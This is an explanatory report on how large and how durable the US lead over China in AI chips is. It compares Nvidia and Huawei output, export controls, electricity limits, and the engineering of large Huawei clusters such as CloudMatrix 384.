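# How long a national lead in AI chips lasts when volume, power and workarounds can substitute for quality

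## What a lead in AI chips is and how it is measured

AI chips are processors for training and running AI models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones and sell far more of them than anyone else, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the parts. China has its own industry, led by the electronics company Huawei, whose chips are slower and made in smaller numbers. Since 2022 the US government has tried to preserve that gap by restricting what China can buy. Chinese companies can compensate by making more chips, linking them into bigger systems, running them on China's plentiful electricity, and getting foreign chips despite the restrictions. How long the American lead lasts depends on how well these substitutes work and on what "lead" means, because the usual measures produce quite different results.

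### The parts of a chip and the firms that make them

"Chip" can mean either a bare piece of silicon or the finished device that a data center buys. An AI chip is the finished device, and it has two main components. The logic die does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies, holds the data and feeds it to the logic die fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. The two sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. Joining all these parts into one package is called advanced packaging.

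A single logic die can't grow much beyond 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chips join two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, Huawei moved to smaller dies with this year's Ascend 950, which has two of about 400 square millimetres, while its predecessor, the Ascend 910C, had two of about 665. The likely reason is yield, the share of dies that work. Defects fall roughly evenly across a wafer, so a big die is much more likely to contain one.

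Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates the logic dies. The HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In China, Huawei designs chips and SMIC, the country's leading contract manufacturer, fabricates them, while the memory makers CXMT and XMC are only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. But a teardown of Huawei's 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms, so some of what counts as Chinese output has been made with foreign parts.

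US export controls affect all of these parts. The October 2022 rule restricted chipmaking machines, along with any chip that combined fast links to other chips (600 gigabytes per second or more) with a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) defines that score as peak operations per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, scores about 15,800. Nvidia responded to the rule by selling China chips with slower links, the A800 and H800. The October 2023 rules restricted those chips too (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025), and Nvidia then introduced a much weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on HBM, on 24 types of chipmaking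 equipment and on 140 more firms and other entities (*Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). The US government has since changed its licensing policy more than once.

### A common unit

Adding up chips of different makes requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. If a chip can't do 8-bit arithmetic, its 16-bit rate is divided by the H100's 16-bit rate instead.

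Under that last rule, Huawei's older 910C, which has no native 8-bit mode, counts as about 0.77 H100e, more than the new Ascend 950 at about 0.5. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million of the 950 and 430,000 of the 910C in 2026. These equal roughly 0.54 million and 0.33 million H100e, which together match Epoch's total of 0.88 million to within rounding.

### Four things called the lead

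Someone who speaks of the lead in AI chips may mean how much faster one American chip is than one Chinese chip, how many more chips the American side makes in a year, how much more computing power it has in total, or how many years China trails. A simple identity connects chip counts and chip quality to the total:

usable computing power = number of chips × performance per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a real workload achieves. The rest is lost while the arithmetic units wait for memory or for other chips. Here are Epoch AI's central estimates for 2026, with utilisation left out:

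| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips made | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9× |
| H100e per average chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6× |
| H100e made | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26× |

In round numbers, Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with a seventh of the performance, for about 25 times less computing power in total. The estimate of Huawei's output rests on a model of its memory supply and could be off by a fair amount. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, Huawei's total computing power would be only 6% of Nvidia's, a gap of about 17 times.

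These measures can move in opposite directions. In 2025 Nvidia made about 4.5 million chips to Huawei's 800,000, or 5.6 times as many, and that gap has narrowed to 3.9 times in a single year. Yet Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that puts Huawei's production at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and a projected 2.2% in 2027. Those figures must refer to computing power, since Huawei was already near 18% by units in 2025. Huawei's share of chips can grow while its share of computing power shrinks, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster.

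All of the above measures flow, the computing power that chipmakers add in a year. Stock is the computing power a country has already installed. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running, if chips take about three months to go from sale to operation. Nvidia's output for 2026 is larger than that whole stock. When output grows this fast, older chips soon make up little of the stock, so a lead in flow becomes a lead in stock within a year or two.

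China's share of the world's AI computing power is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5% at the end of 2025, against more than 70% for five American companies. That count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about 14% of the world total at the midpoint. A companion ChinaTalk piece based its estimate on how much computing power Chinese models need and reached nearly the same number, though its author concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

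Changing the unit matters about as much as changing what goes into the count. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data but measures it in gigawatts, which puts China's share at around 11%, compared with 5% by peak arithmetic. The difference suggests that Chinese-owned chips draw about twice as much electricity per unit of peak arithmetic as the world average. The gigawatt figure is therefore a reasonable guide to how much data center capacity China has filled, but not to how much computing it can do.

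A lead can also be measured in years. The Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, a chip from 2022, so Epoch AI puts Huawei about four years behind. A lag in years implies a performance ratio of 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the leader's doubling time. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data center chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth (the rate at which memory delivers data) has taken about 3.4 years to double. A four-year lag should then mean a gap of about 7 times in arithmetic speed but only 2.3 times in bandwidth. Nvidia's B300 leads the better version of the Ascend 950, the 950DT, by 6.75 times in 4-bit arithmetic and 2 times in bandwidth. "Four years behind", "seven times slower" and "half the memory bandwidth" are therefore roughly equivalent descriptions of the same gap.

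Unlike the lag, the ratio also jumps around with release dates. Epoch AI expects the per-chip gap to reach about 17.5 times next year, which matches the ratio of the 35 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) of Nvidia's new Rubin chip to the Ascend 950's 2. But Huawei has since brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027. *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* (2026), a Russian trade-press report, lists that chip at 4 petaflops, which would reduce the gap to about 9 times.

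### When volume can replace quality

The identity makes substitution look easy: if a chip is seven times weaker, make seven times as many. To match Nvidia's 2026 output with its present mix of chips, Huawei would need about 39 million of them. If its utilisation were only three quarters of Nvidia's, it would need 52 million. The trouble is that the number of chips is not a free choice. It is the smallest of the numbers that the available logic wafers, memory, packaging, power and money would each allow:

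number of chips = min(W/w, M/m, K/k, E/e, B/b)

Capital letters stand for the total supply of wafers, memory, packaging capacity, electricity and budget, and small letters for how much of each one chip needs. The input with the smallest quotient is the binding constraint, and only more of that input raises output until another quotient becomes the smallest. Epoch AI judges that HBM is Huawei's binding constraint in 2026. Demand does not seem to limit Huawei's output. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that Eric Xu, who heads the company, has acknowledged that it lacks the production capacity to satisfy even its Chinese customers.

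If memory limits production, a supply of M gigabytes is enough for M/m chips with m gigabytes each, and usable computing power is M × (performance per chip ÷ m) × utilisation. The relevant measure of chip quality is then performance per gigabyte. If electricity is the limit, it is performance per watt, and if money is the limit, it is performance per dollar. The gap on these measures can differ a lot from the per-chip gap. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's 2026 chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte as the Ascend chips that Huawei can build with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The per-chip gap is much larger because Nvidia's chips also carry more memory.

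The gap per dollar is less stable. Epoch assumed a price of $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, Nvidia's chip provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but no more memory bandwidth per dollar. The memory shortage has since pushed the 950DT above 250,000 yuan, or $37,000, according to a Reuters report cited by Inc. Russia. At that price, Nvidia's chip provides about 6 times as much arithmetic per dollar and nearly twice as much bandwidth.

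Volume can replace quality when a country has enough of every input to build and run the extra chips, and when the workload can be split across them without losing too much utilisation. A country with spare electricity can use less efficient chips, but the spare electricity doesn't help if a memory shortage is holding up chip packaging. If each weak chip needs nearly as much of a scarce input as a strong one, getting the same computing power from weak chips uses more of that input.

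### What the headline comparison leaves out

H100-equivalents (H100e) count only peak arithmetic speed, so they mislead most when memory limits the work. To generate text, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and its arithmetic units often sit idle while it does. The standard example is the H20, which Nvidia built to comply with the 2023 limits. It has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its contemporary, the H200, but plenty of memory bandwidth. The roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought count as only 224,000 H100e, yet ChinaTalk describes the H20 as arguably better than an H100 at serving a finished model to users. The Ascend 960DT should be similar, as it will have less than half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's B200 but 20% more memory bandwidth. The 26-fold gap therefore probably overstates Nvidia's advantage in work limited by memory.

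Software causes an error in the opposite direction. In one set of measurements that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (fragments of text) per second per chip with one software framework and 9,228 with another, so a comparison of peak rates can be far off. Huawei's programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's, and Epoch thinks the real performance of Huawei's chips today is lower than the H100e figures imply. I don't expect the two errors to cancel, because their sizes differ between, for example, a memory-hungry job on well-tuned software and a large training run on poorly tuned software.

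Nvidia and Huawei don't account for all American and Chinese output, and counting Nvidia alone understates American output considerably. Google designs its own AI chips, the TPUs, which TSMC manufactures through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates that Google held almost 4 million H100e of TPUs by the end of 2025, about a fifth of all the AI computing power sold worldwide. Amazon and AMD also design AI chips.

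Huawei supplies much of China's AI chip output, but far from all of it. According to industry figures in *Çin pazarında yapay zekâ depremi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, Huawei supplied 28% of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Alibaba's chip arm T-Head supplied 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Most of the other firms' chips are weaker than Huawei's, so they add less computing power than their unit counts suggest. By ChinaTalk's tally, Chinese designers other than Huawei have supplied just under a quarter of the computing power from domestic firms so far. If that proportion holds for 2026, including them would narrow the gap with Nvidia from 26 times to about 20, before adding Google, Amazon and AMD to the American side.

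Some of Nvidia's output also ends up in China. According to the same industry figures, Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips there in the first half of 2026, more than Huawei's 572,000, although Xu says Ascend has since overtaken Nvidia. Nvidia's chips in China count towards both its production and China's stock, so comparing the two companies' output does not measure how much computing power each country has.

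## Four views of how long the lead will last

Almost everyone accepts that American AI chips are better than Chinese ones and far more numerous. Even Huawei's leaders say their chips are behind. People disagree about the next few years, and their forecasts fall roughly into four groups. Some expect the lead to last past 2030, while others expect Chinese volume and engineering to erase it. A third group thinks electricity will matter more than chips, and a fourth thinks the export controls meant to protect the lead don't work or make things worse. A person can hold more than one of these views, and several of the best-known advocates have a financial stake in theirs.

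### Worse chips and fewer chips multiply

The case for a long lead is mostly multiplication. Chris McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, set it out for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, after the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a better chip than any it had allowed before. The argument goes:

1. The computing power a country produces is the number of chips it makes times the performance of each.
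2. Huawei's best chip is about five times weaker than Nvidia's. By late 2027 it will be seventeen times weaker, because export controls keep SMIC from buying the machines it needs to make denser chips.
3. The same controls limit how many chips China can make.
4. Nvidia is raising both its output and the performance of each chip every year.

So Huawei's share of the total shrinks even while its own production grows quickly.

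McGuire then gave Huawei production figures that looked much too high at the time, starting from double the highest public estimate for 2025:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei chips | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's chip count as a share of Nvidia's | 18% | 30% | 40% |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | 5% | 4% | 2% |

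All of the loss in Huawei's share of computing power comes from quality. The figures imply that the average Nvidia chip goes from under 4 times the performance of a Huawei chip to about 20 times, though the 20 is approximate because the 2% is rounded. Nvidia's average rises this fast because McGuire assumes that Nvidia releases a new chip every year, and that each chip makes up 20% of production in its first year and 80% in its second. This is probably the most important assumption to track. Nvidia's densest Rubin Ultra racks have reportedly slipped to 2028, and further delays would make the performance gap grow more slowly.

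With the production figures McGuire thought more likely (400,000, 1 million and 2 million chips), Huawei would have under 3% of Nvidia's computing power, falling to 1% by 2027. McGuire also says that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production would leave it below half of Nvidia's total. This is correct, since if 4 million chips give 2%, then 80 million give about 40%. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire estimated that Huawei would need about 200 million chips to match Nvidia in 2027, which would take 11 million wafers a year even with generous yields. TSMC makes about 17 million wafers a year for all its customers.

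The "aggressive" figure of 800,000 for 2025 was about right, if Epoch AI's later estimate is correct. The conclusion still holds, since Epoch puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026.

The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) reached similar numbers by converting five analysts' estimates into a common unit. The estimates put the computing power Huawei would produce at 1 to 4% of the total for all American chip firms in 2025, and 1 to 2% in 2026. The analysts disagreed a lot about whether that percentage would rise or fall. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had the highest estimate for 2025 and the lowest for 2026, because it expected manufacturing bottlenecks to cut Huawei's output by more than half.

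In *China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, the historian Chris Miller (2025) presented the Institute's medians to a Senate subcommittee. The medians for China's capacity to make the most advanced chips were less than 5% of the West's in both 2026 and 2027. Miller compared this with China's 20% share of the world economy and concluded that having only 5% of the world's AI computing power was "a major roadblock". But the medians cover only chips that China makes, and it also buys, rents and smuggles foreign ones. ChinaTalk's count, which includes those chips, came to about 14% of the world's stock.

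Miller claims only that the lead will last "several years", and McGuire's production calculations stop in 2027. The argument for a lead past 2030 depends on China not having EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. McGuire told ChinaTalk that China might learn to make everything on earth except an EUV machine. Epoch AI's production model also points to a lead through 2030, even with a very optimistic expansion of Chinese memory production.

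Anthropic's *2028* (2026) goes further and argues that a lead in chips reinforces itself, because more computing power lets a lab run more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and better models then help to build their successors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on McGuire's percentages for the size of the lead, so its paper isn't independent evidence of that size.

The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the US government has tightened the controls and stopped Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models (distillation). American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. In the other, the government has left the loopholes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind despite China's weak chip production. The United States could therefore keep its lead in making chips but lose most of the advantage in AI that this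 lead was supposed to bring.

Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would gain from the measures it recommends. McGuire does not sell chips or models, but worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, whose administration expanded the controls.

### Volume and system engineering make up for weak chips

Huawei's leaders start from the same weakness and draw the opposite conclusion. Eric Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech to customers, presented the company's strategy, which comes down to this:

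1. Chinese factories will lag in process nodes, the generations of chip manufacturing, "for a relatively long time", so Huawei has to build on the nodes it can get.
2. Customers need computing power from whole systems and don't much care how strong each chip is.
3. Huawei has three decades of experience in networking and can make thousands of chips work like one computer.
4. China can make enough chips to fill these systems.

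So China can meet its long-term demand for computing power without the best chips.

Huawei calls such a system a SuperPoD. Xu promised the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which joins up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips, for the last quarter of 2026. According to Xu, it will have 56.8 times as many processors as the Nvidia system due at around the same time, and 6.7 times the computing power. By those figures, each Huawei processor has about an eighth of the computing power of an Nvidia one, which fits the gap in chip quality that McGuire describes. Xu also announced a SuperCluster that joins 64 of these SuperPoDs, with more than 520,000 chips in all. Huawei had already installed more than 300 of its earlier 384-chip systems by September 2025, or about 115,000 chips if all of them were full.

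Xu also promised to double computing power with each yearly generation of chips through 2028. This is faster than the 1.43-year doubling time that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's chips, so the per-chip gap would narrow if Nvidia kept to its historical pace. But Nvidia's roadmap is faster than its historical pace, so the long-lead camp expects the gap to widen.

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, made a similar case in a *People's Daily* interview, translated in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research* (Schneider, 2025). He said that Huawei uses "mathematics to compensate for physics" and clusters to compensate for its individual chips, which are one generation behind. He added that stacking and clustering already bring China's results level with the state of the art.

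Huawei (2026) announced LogicFolding in May, a chip design that stacks layers of circuits to shorten the wiring and fit in more transistors without printing smaller ones. The company expects its high-end chips to reach the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. If the design works at scale, it weakens the claim that China can't progress without EUV machines. But Epoch AI doesn't expect an Ascend chip with LogicFolding until 2030, so it can't do much to reduce the lead before then.

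People on this side often cite SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* for numbers on volume. It estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If all that capacity went to Ascend, it would produce tens of millions of logic dies a year. But SMIC has other customers and products, and a logic die isn't a finished chip. McGuire cites another SemiAnalysis estimate in which Huawei could get as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it wouldn't have enough high-bandwidth memory.

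Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" and that manufacturing is the one thing it can certainly do. In April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned him about selling chips to China. A critical commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, summarises his answer as a mixture of claims that are hard to reconcile: Nvidia's chips are far better, yet China already has all the chipmaking capacity it needs and unlimited energy.

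Huang wants to sell to China, and McGuire points out that US policy lets Nvidia profit from praising Huawei. If Washington allows only chips slightly better than the best Chinese one, Nvidia can sell more advanced chips when officials think more highly of Huawei's. Huawei wants customers to believe in the SuperPoDs it sells, but Schneider thinks it also has reason to play down its abilities so that Washington will see less need for strict controls.

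Huawei claims less than some of its admirers do. Xu promised the world's most powerful single system and enough computing power for customers, but did not say that China would match the United States in total computing power produced, which is what McGuire's figures measure.

### Electricity decides

An AI chip needs a data center with power, and in the United States that can take longer to get than the chip. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. The argument for putting electricity first is:

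1. A chip does no work until someone connects it to power.
2. American companies already own chips that they can't power.
3. The American grid has almost no spare capacity, and new power plants and grid connections take years.
4. China adds generating capacity faster than anyone else and can afford to run inefficient chips.

So the United States won't be able to turn its lead in chips into an equal lead in working computing power.

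CSIS supports this by pointing out that data center companies care most about how soon a site can get electricity, and will pay heavily to get it sooner. Elon Musk's company xAI rented portable gas generators for its data center in Memphis, although they cost far more to run than a large power plant. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, the wait for a grid connection can reach seven years.

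Alvin Graylin notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, that China builds more new electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* estimates that by 2030 China will be able to power the equivalent of 280 gigawatts of data centers with American hardware, more than twice what the United States can. Huawei's systems need 2.5 times as much energy for the same computing power, so using them would lower the figure to about 110 gigawatts, which Rhodium judges is still enough to match American computing power.

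The four premises show that electricity could hold the United States back. But China would also need chips to catch up, and because it lacks them, Rhodium doesn't conclude that China will match the United States. On chips, the electricity argument depends on Huawei's argument about volume.

A limit on electricity also constrains computing power less than it seems to, because performance per megawatt is growing quickly. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation. An American company with a fixed supply of electricity could still increase its computing power several times over by replacing its chips. A shortage of electricity would then slow the growth of American computing power, and perhaps leave older chips idle, but wouldn't stop it.

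Miller, who expects a lasting lead in chips, also thinks the United States has a "severe disadvantage" in electricity, and quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who expected energy to run short before money did. Zuckerberg has an interest in saying this, because Meta would benefit from faster permits and grid connections. Ren also lists electricity among China's advantages, but has an interest in doing so as the founder of a company whose systems need so much of it.

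### The controls leak, backfire or target the wrong contest

Critics of the export controls don't all make the same complaint, but the complaints add up to one case against expecting much from the lead:

1. Chinese companies get American computing power despite the controls, by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or distilling American models.
2. By keeping Nvidia out, the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market and a reason to replace foreign technology.
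3. The economic and political benefits of AI come from using it widely, for which cheap models slightly behind the best are good enough.

So the lead will shrink faster than production figures suggest, and will be worth less while it lasts.

The Institute for Progress, which supports the controls, has published some of the best evidence on how much leaks matter. It estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. If smugglers diverted 4% of American firms' output, the ratio would fall to about 11. A small leak has such a large effect because China makes so few AI chips itself. The diverted 4% would equal about 276,000 Nvidia B300 chips, while the Institute expected all Chinese chipmakers together to produce the equivalent of 167,000.

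The backfire argument draws on Nvidia's falling share of the Chinese market. Huang says the company had about 95% of it before the controls. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites the brokerage Bernstein, which put Nvidia and Huawei at about 40% each in 2025 and predicted 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei in 2026. By the time President Trump agreed to H200 sales, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips.

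Two things weaken this account. The industry figures that Yeniçağ reported for the first half of 2026 imply that Nvidia still supplied about a third of the AI chips shipped in China, more than Huawei did. Bernstein may have been wrong, or the two sources may define the market differently. Also, by 2026 Beijing was partly responsible for keeping Nvidia out. Graylin, who thinks the controls are counterproductive, writes that Chinese companies need their government's approval to buy the H200, and that the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had suggested that none had been sold so far. The Institute for Progress had predicted something like this, arguing that Beijing would create demand for domestic chips whatever Washington sold.

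It's also unclear how much a protected market helps Huawei, which already sells everything it can make. More customers won't get it more memory, at least not soon. The benefit is easier to see among the Chinese firms that make chipmaking machines. Rhodium finds that sales at China's five largest toolmakers have grown by about 36% a year since mid-2024, while the five leading foreign toolmakers' sales in China have fallen by about 3% a year. Foreign firms still have roughly three quarters of the Chinese market for these machines. Anthropic replies that Beijing's big semiconductor programmes began years before the controls, so some of this growth would have happened anyway. The backfire argument is hard to settle because nobody can observe how China's industry would have developed without the controls.

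The leak and backfire arguments conflict somewhat, because every Nvidia chip that gets into China leaves less reason to struggle with Huawei's software.

Graylin mainly argues that Washington has misunderstood the contest. American companies are chasing the most capable model, while Chinese companies are putting "good enough" models into as many products as possible. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. The Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year cost about a tenth as much to use as leading American ones. Rhodium similarly reports that Beijing wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027.

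But wide use needs computing power too. Rhodium warns that agents that carry out long, many-step tasks will need a "massive expansion" of Chinese data centers, because phones and factory machines can't run them on their own. A chip shortage could therefore hold back deployment as well as research, and cheap models avoid that problem only for simpler jobs.

Graylin has spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China, and people in that line of work generally do better when trade is open. But Graylin also concedes points that weaken the essay's case, accepting that the controls on chipmaking machines have had a near-term effect, that Chinese alternatives remain one to two generations behind, and that some controls serve real security purposes.

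### Where the views part

Much of the argument comes down to five questions of fact.

1. How well do systems of weak chips work? Huawei's strategy depends on the answer, but McGuire's doesn't. When McGuire analysed this in government, the working assumption was that China could link its chips with no loss at all. Good results from SuperPoDs would therefore leave McGuire's sums about where they are, while bad results would make the American lead larger.

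2. How many chips can China make? Rhodium estimates that Chinese factories could produce enough logic dies for anywhere from 1.2 million to more than 6 million Ascend chips in 2027. The answer depends on yield, on how much capacity goes to AI instead of phones, and on whether there is enough memory to finish the chips.

3. Does electricity limit the United States before chips do? CSIS thought that it already did in 2025. McGuire and the Institute for Progress count chips when companies make or acquire them, whether or not anyone has switched them on, so their ratios would overstate the American lead if many chips sat idle.

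4. How much computing power gets round the controls, or comes through them with a licence? McGuire estimates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power that year than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Since a government can allow or stop such sales in a day, this is harder to forecast than a factory's yield.

5. What does more computing power buy? Graylin says that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12 to 14 months to two or three, even as the controls tightened, and concludes that denying chips doesn't hold a competitor back for long. Anthropic also sees a gap of only months, but attributes it to smuggled chips, rented data centers and distillation, and expects it to widen if the US government stops them. If Graylin is right, even a tenfold lead in chips might be worth only a few months.

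## Whether many weaker chips can do the work of fewer strong ones

Some AI work can be split across chips without losing efficiency. If a thousand people want answers from a small model, a company can put a copy of the model on every chip, and the chips never have to communicate. Ten slow chips then serve as many people as one chip that is ten times faster, although each person waits longer. But leading models don't fit on one chip. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. Just storing them at one byte each takes at least five of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips.

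### Why chips have to exchange data

Each step of training runs a batch of text through the model, measures the errors and adjusts the model's parameters. Companies divide this work among chips in several ways at once. A chip can take part of every layer, a few whole layers, part of a long text, or part of the batch. Chips that share a layer have to add up their partial results before any of them can start on the next layer. Chips that work on different parts of the batch have to average the adjustments they calculate before the next step.

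Most of the traffic between chips can stay between neighbours. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Huawei paper on the network design behind the company's largest systems, analyses the traffic for an in-house model with 2 trillion parameters. Splitting layers and long texts across chips produced 97% of the traffic, and the chips that share a layer usually sit in a group of 8 to 64. Averaging corrections across the batch produced only 1.3%, but that data usually has to travel much further.

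Weak chips make the exchange harder. Suppose a company replaces 8 strong chips that share a layer with 40 chips that are each a fifth as fast. The arithmetic takes as long as before. To combine the partial results by a standard method, each of N chips sends about 2(N − 1)/N times the layer's output, which is 1.75 times the output with 8 chips and 1.95 times with 40. Each weak chip therefore sends slightly more data than a strong one, although it does only a fifth of the arithmetic, and it needs links that are at least as fast. Huawei's Ascend 910C can send 0.4 terabytes per second to its neighbours, and Nvidia's Blackwell can send 0.9, so the exchange would take about 2.5 times as long on 40 Ascends as on 8 Blackwells. Good software hides some of the delay by computing one batch while another is in transit.

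Failures also become more frequent as the number of parts grows, and one failure can stop an entire training run. If each link lasts five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links will lose one about every 26 minutes. Liao and colleagues estimate that an 8,192-chip system with a conventional network would have a network failure every 13.8 hours. If each repair took 75 minutes, the system would be down about 8% of the time. Optical cables cause about 90% of these failures, so Huawei's design uses far fewer of them, which raises the estimated time between failures to 98.5 hours. Each rack also has a spare chip that takes over if one of the other 64 breaks.

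### CloudMatrix 384 against Nvidia's 72-chip rack

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, from 2025, is the best-documented attempt to make up for weak chips with a bigger system. It has 384 Ascend 910C chips in 12 racks, plus 4 racks that contain only switches. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the SemiAnalysis figures in absolute terms:

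| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| High-bandwidth memory (terabytes) | 13.8 | 49.2 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 576 | 1,229 | 2.1 |
| Power draw (kilowatts) | 145 | 559 | 3.9 |
| Watts per teraflop | 0.81 | 1.87 | 2.3 |

Patel and colleagues' own page gives slightly worse power figures for Huawei, with 4.1 times the total draw and 2.5 times the power per unit of computing.

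Each Ascend chip has 31% of the arithmetic speed of a Blackwell chip but uses 72% as much power, counting each chip's share of the network. To match the Nvidia rack's speed, Huawei would need about 230 chips and 335 kilowatts. Patel and colleagues think the extra power matters little in China, where electricity is plentiful and chips are scarce.

Huawei's CloudMatrix is more powerful than a single Nvidia rack, but it uses 384 chips to the rack's 72. The same number of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would fill five and a third racks and provide 960 petaflops, more than three times as much as CloudMatrix. Huawei's system does have an advantage in that its fast network connects more chips. Each Nvidia chip can exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second within its rack but only 100 outside it, while all 384 CloudMatrix chips can exchange data at about 400. For jobs that need more than 72 closely connected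 chips, Huawei's links are therefore about four times as fast as those between Nvidia racks.

Linking so many chips optically is expensive. CloudMatrix needs 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip, to convert signals between electricity and light. Nvidia announced a 256-chip optical system in 2022 but never put it into production because it was too expensive, used too much power and was too unreliable. Huawei has more reason to accept these drawbacks because it can't get stronger chips.

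### Prefill and decode

A model first processes the user's whole prompt at once, in a stage called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time, in a stage called decode. Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, while memory bandwidth usually limits decode.

Using one parameter on one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Huawei's Ascend 950PR can do 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and read 1.6 trillion bytes per second from memory, or 625 operations for every byte. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it therefore has to use each one-byte parameter on about 310 tokens per read. The 950DT reads 4 trillion bytes per second, so it needs only 125 tokens. A 4,000-token prompt exceeds both thresholds. In decode, the chip generates one token at a time for each user, so a 950DT would have to serve at least 125 users together. In practice it would need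 more, because it also has to read a separate record of each user's conversation.

This is why Huawei sells two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same logic dies. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and is for prefill and recommendation systems, such as those in online shops. The 950DT has 2.5 times the memory bandwidth and is for decode and training. The split also saves high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei lacks. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is closer to the ordinary low-power kind.

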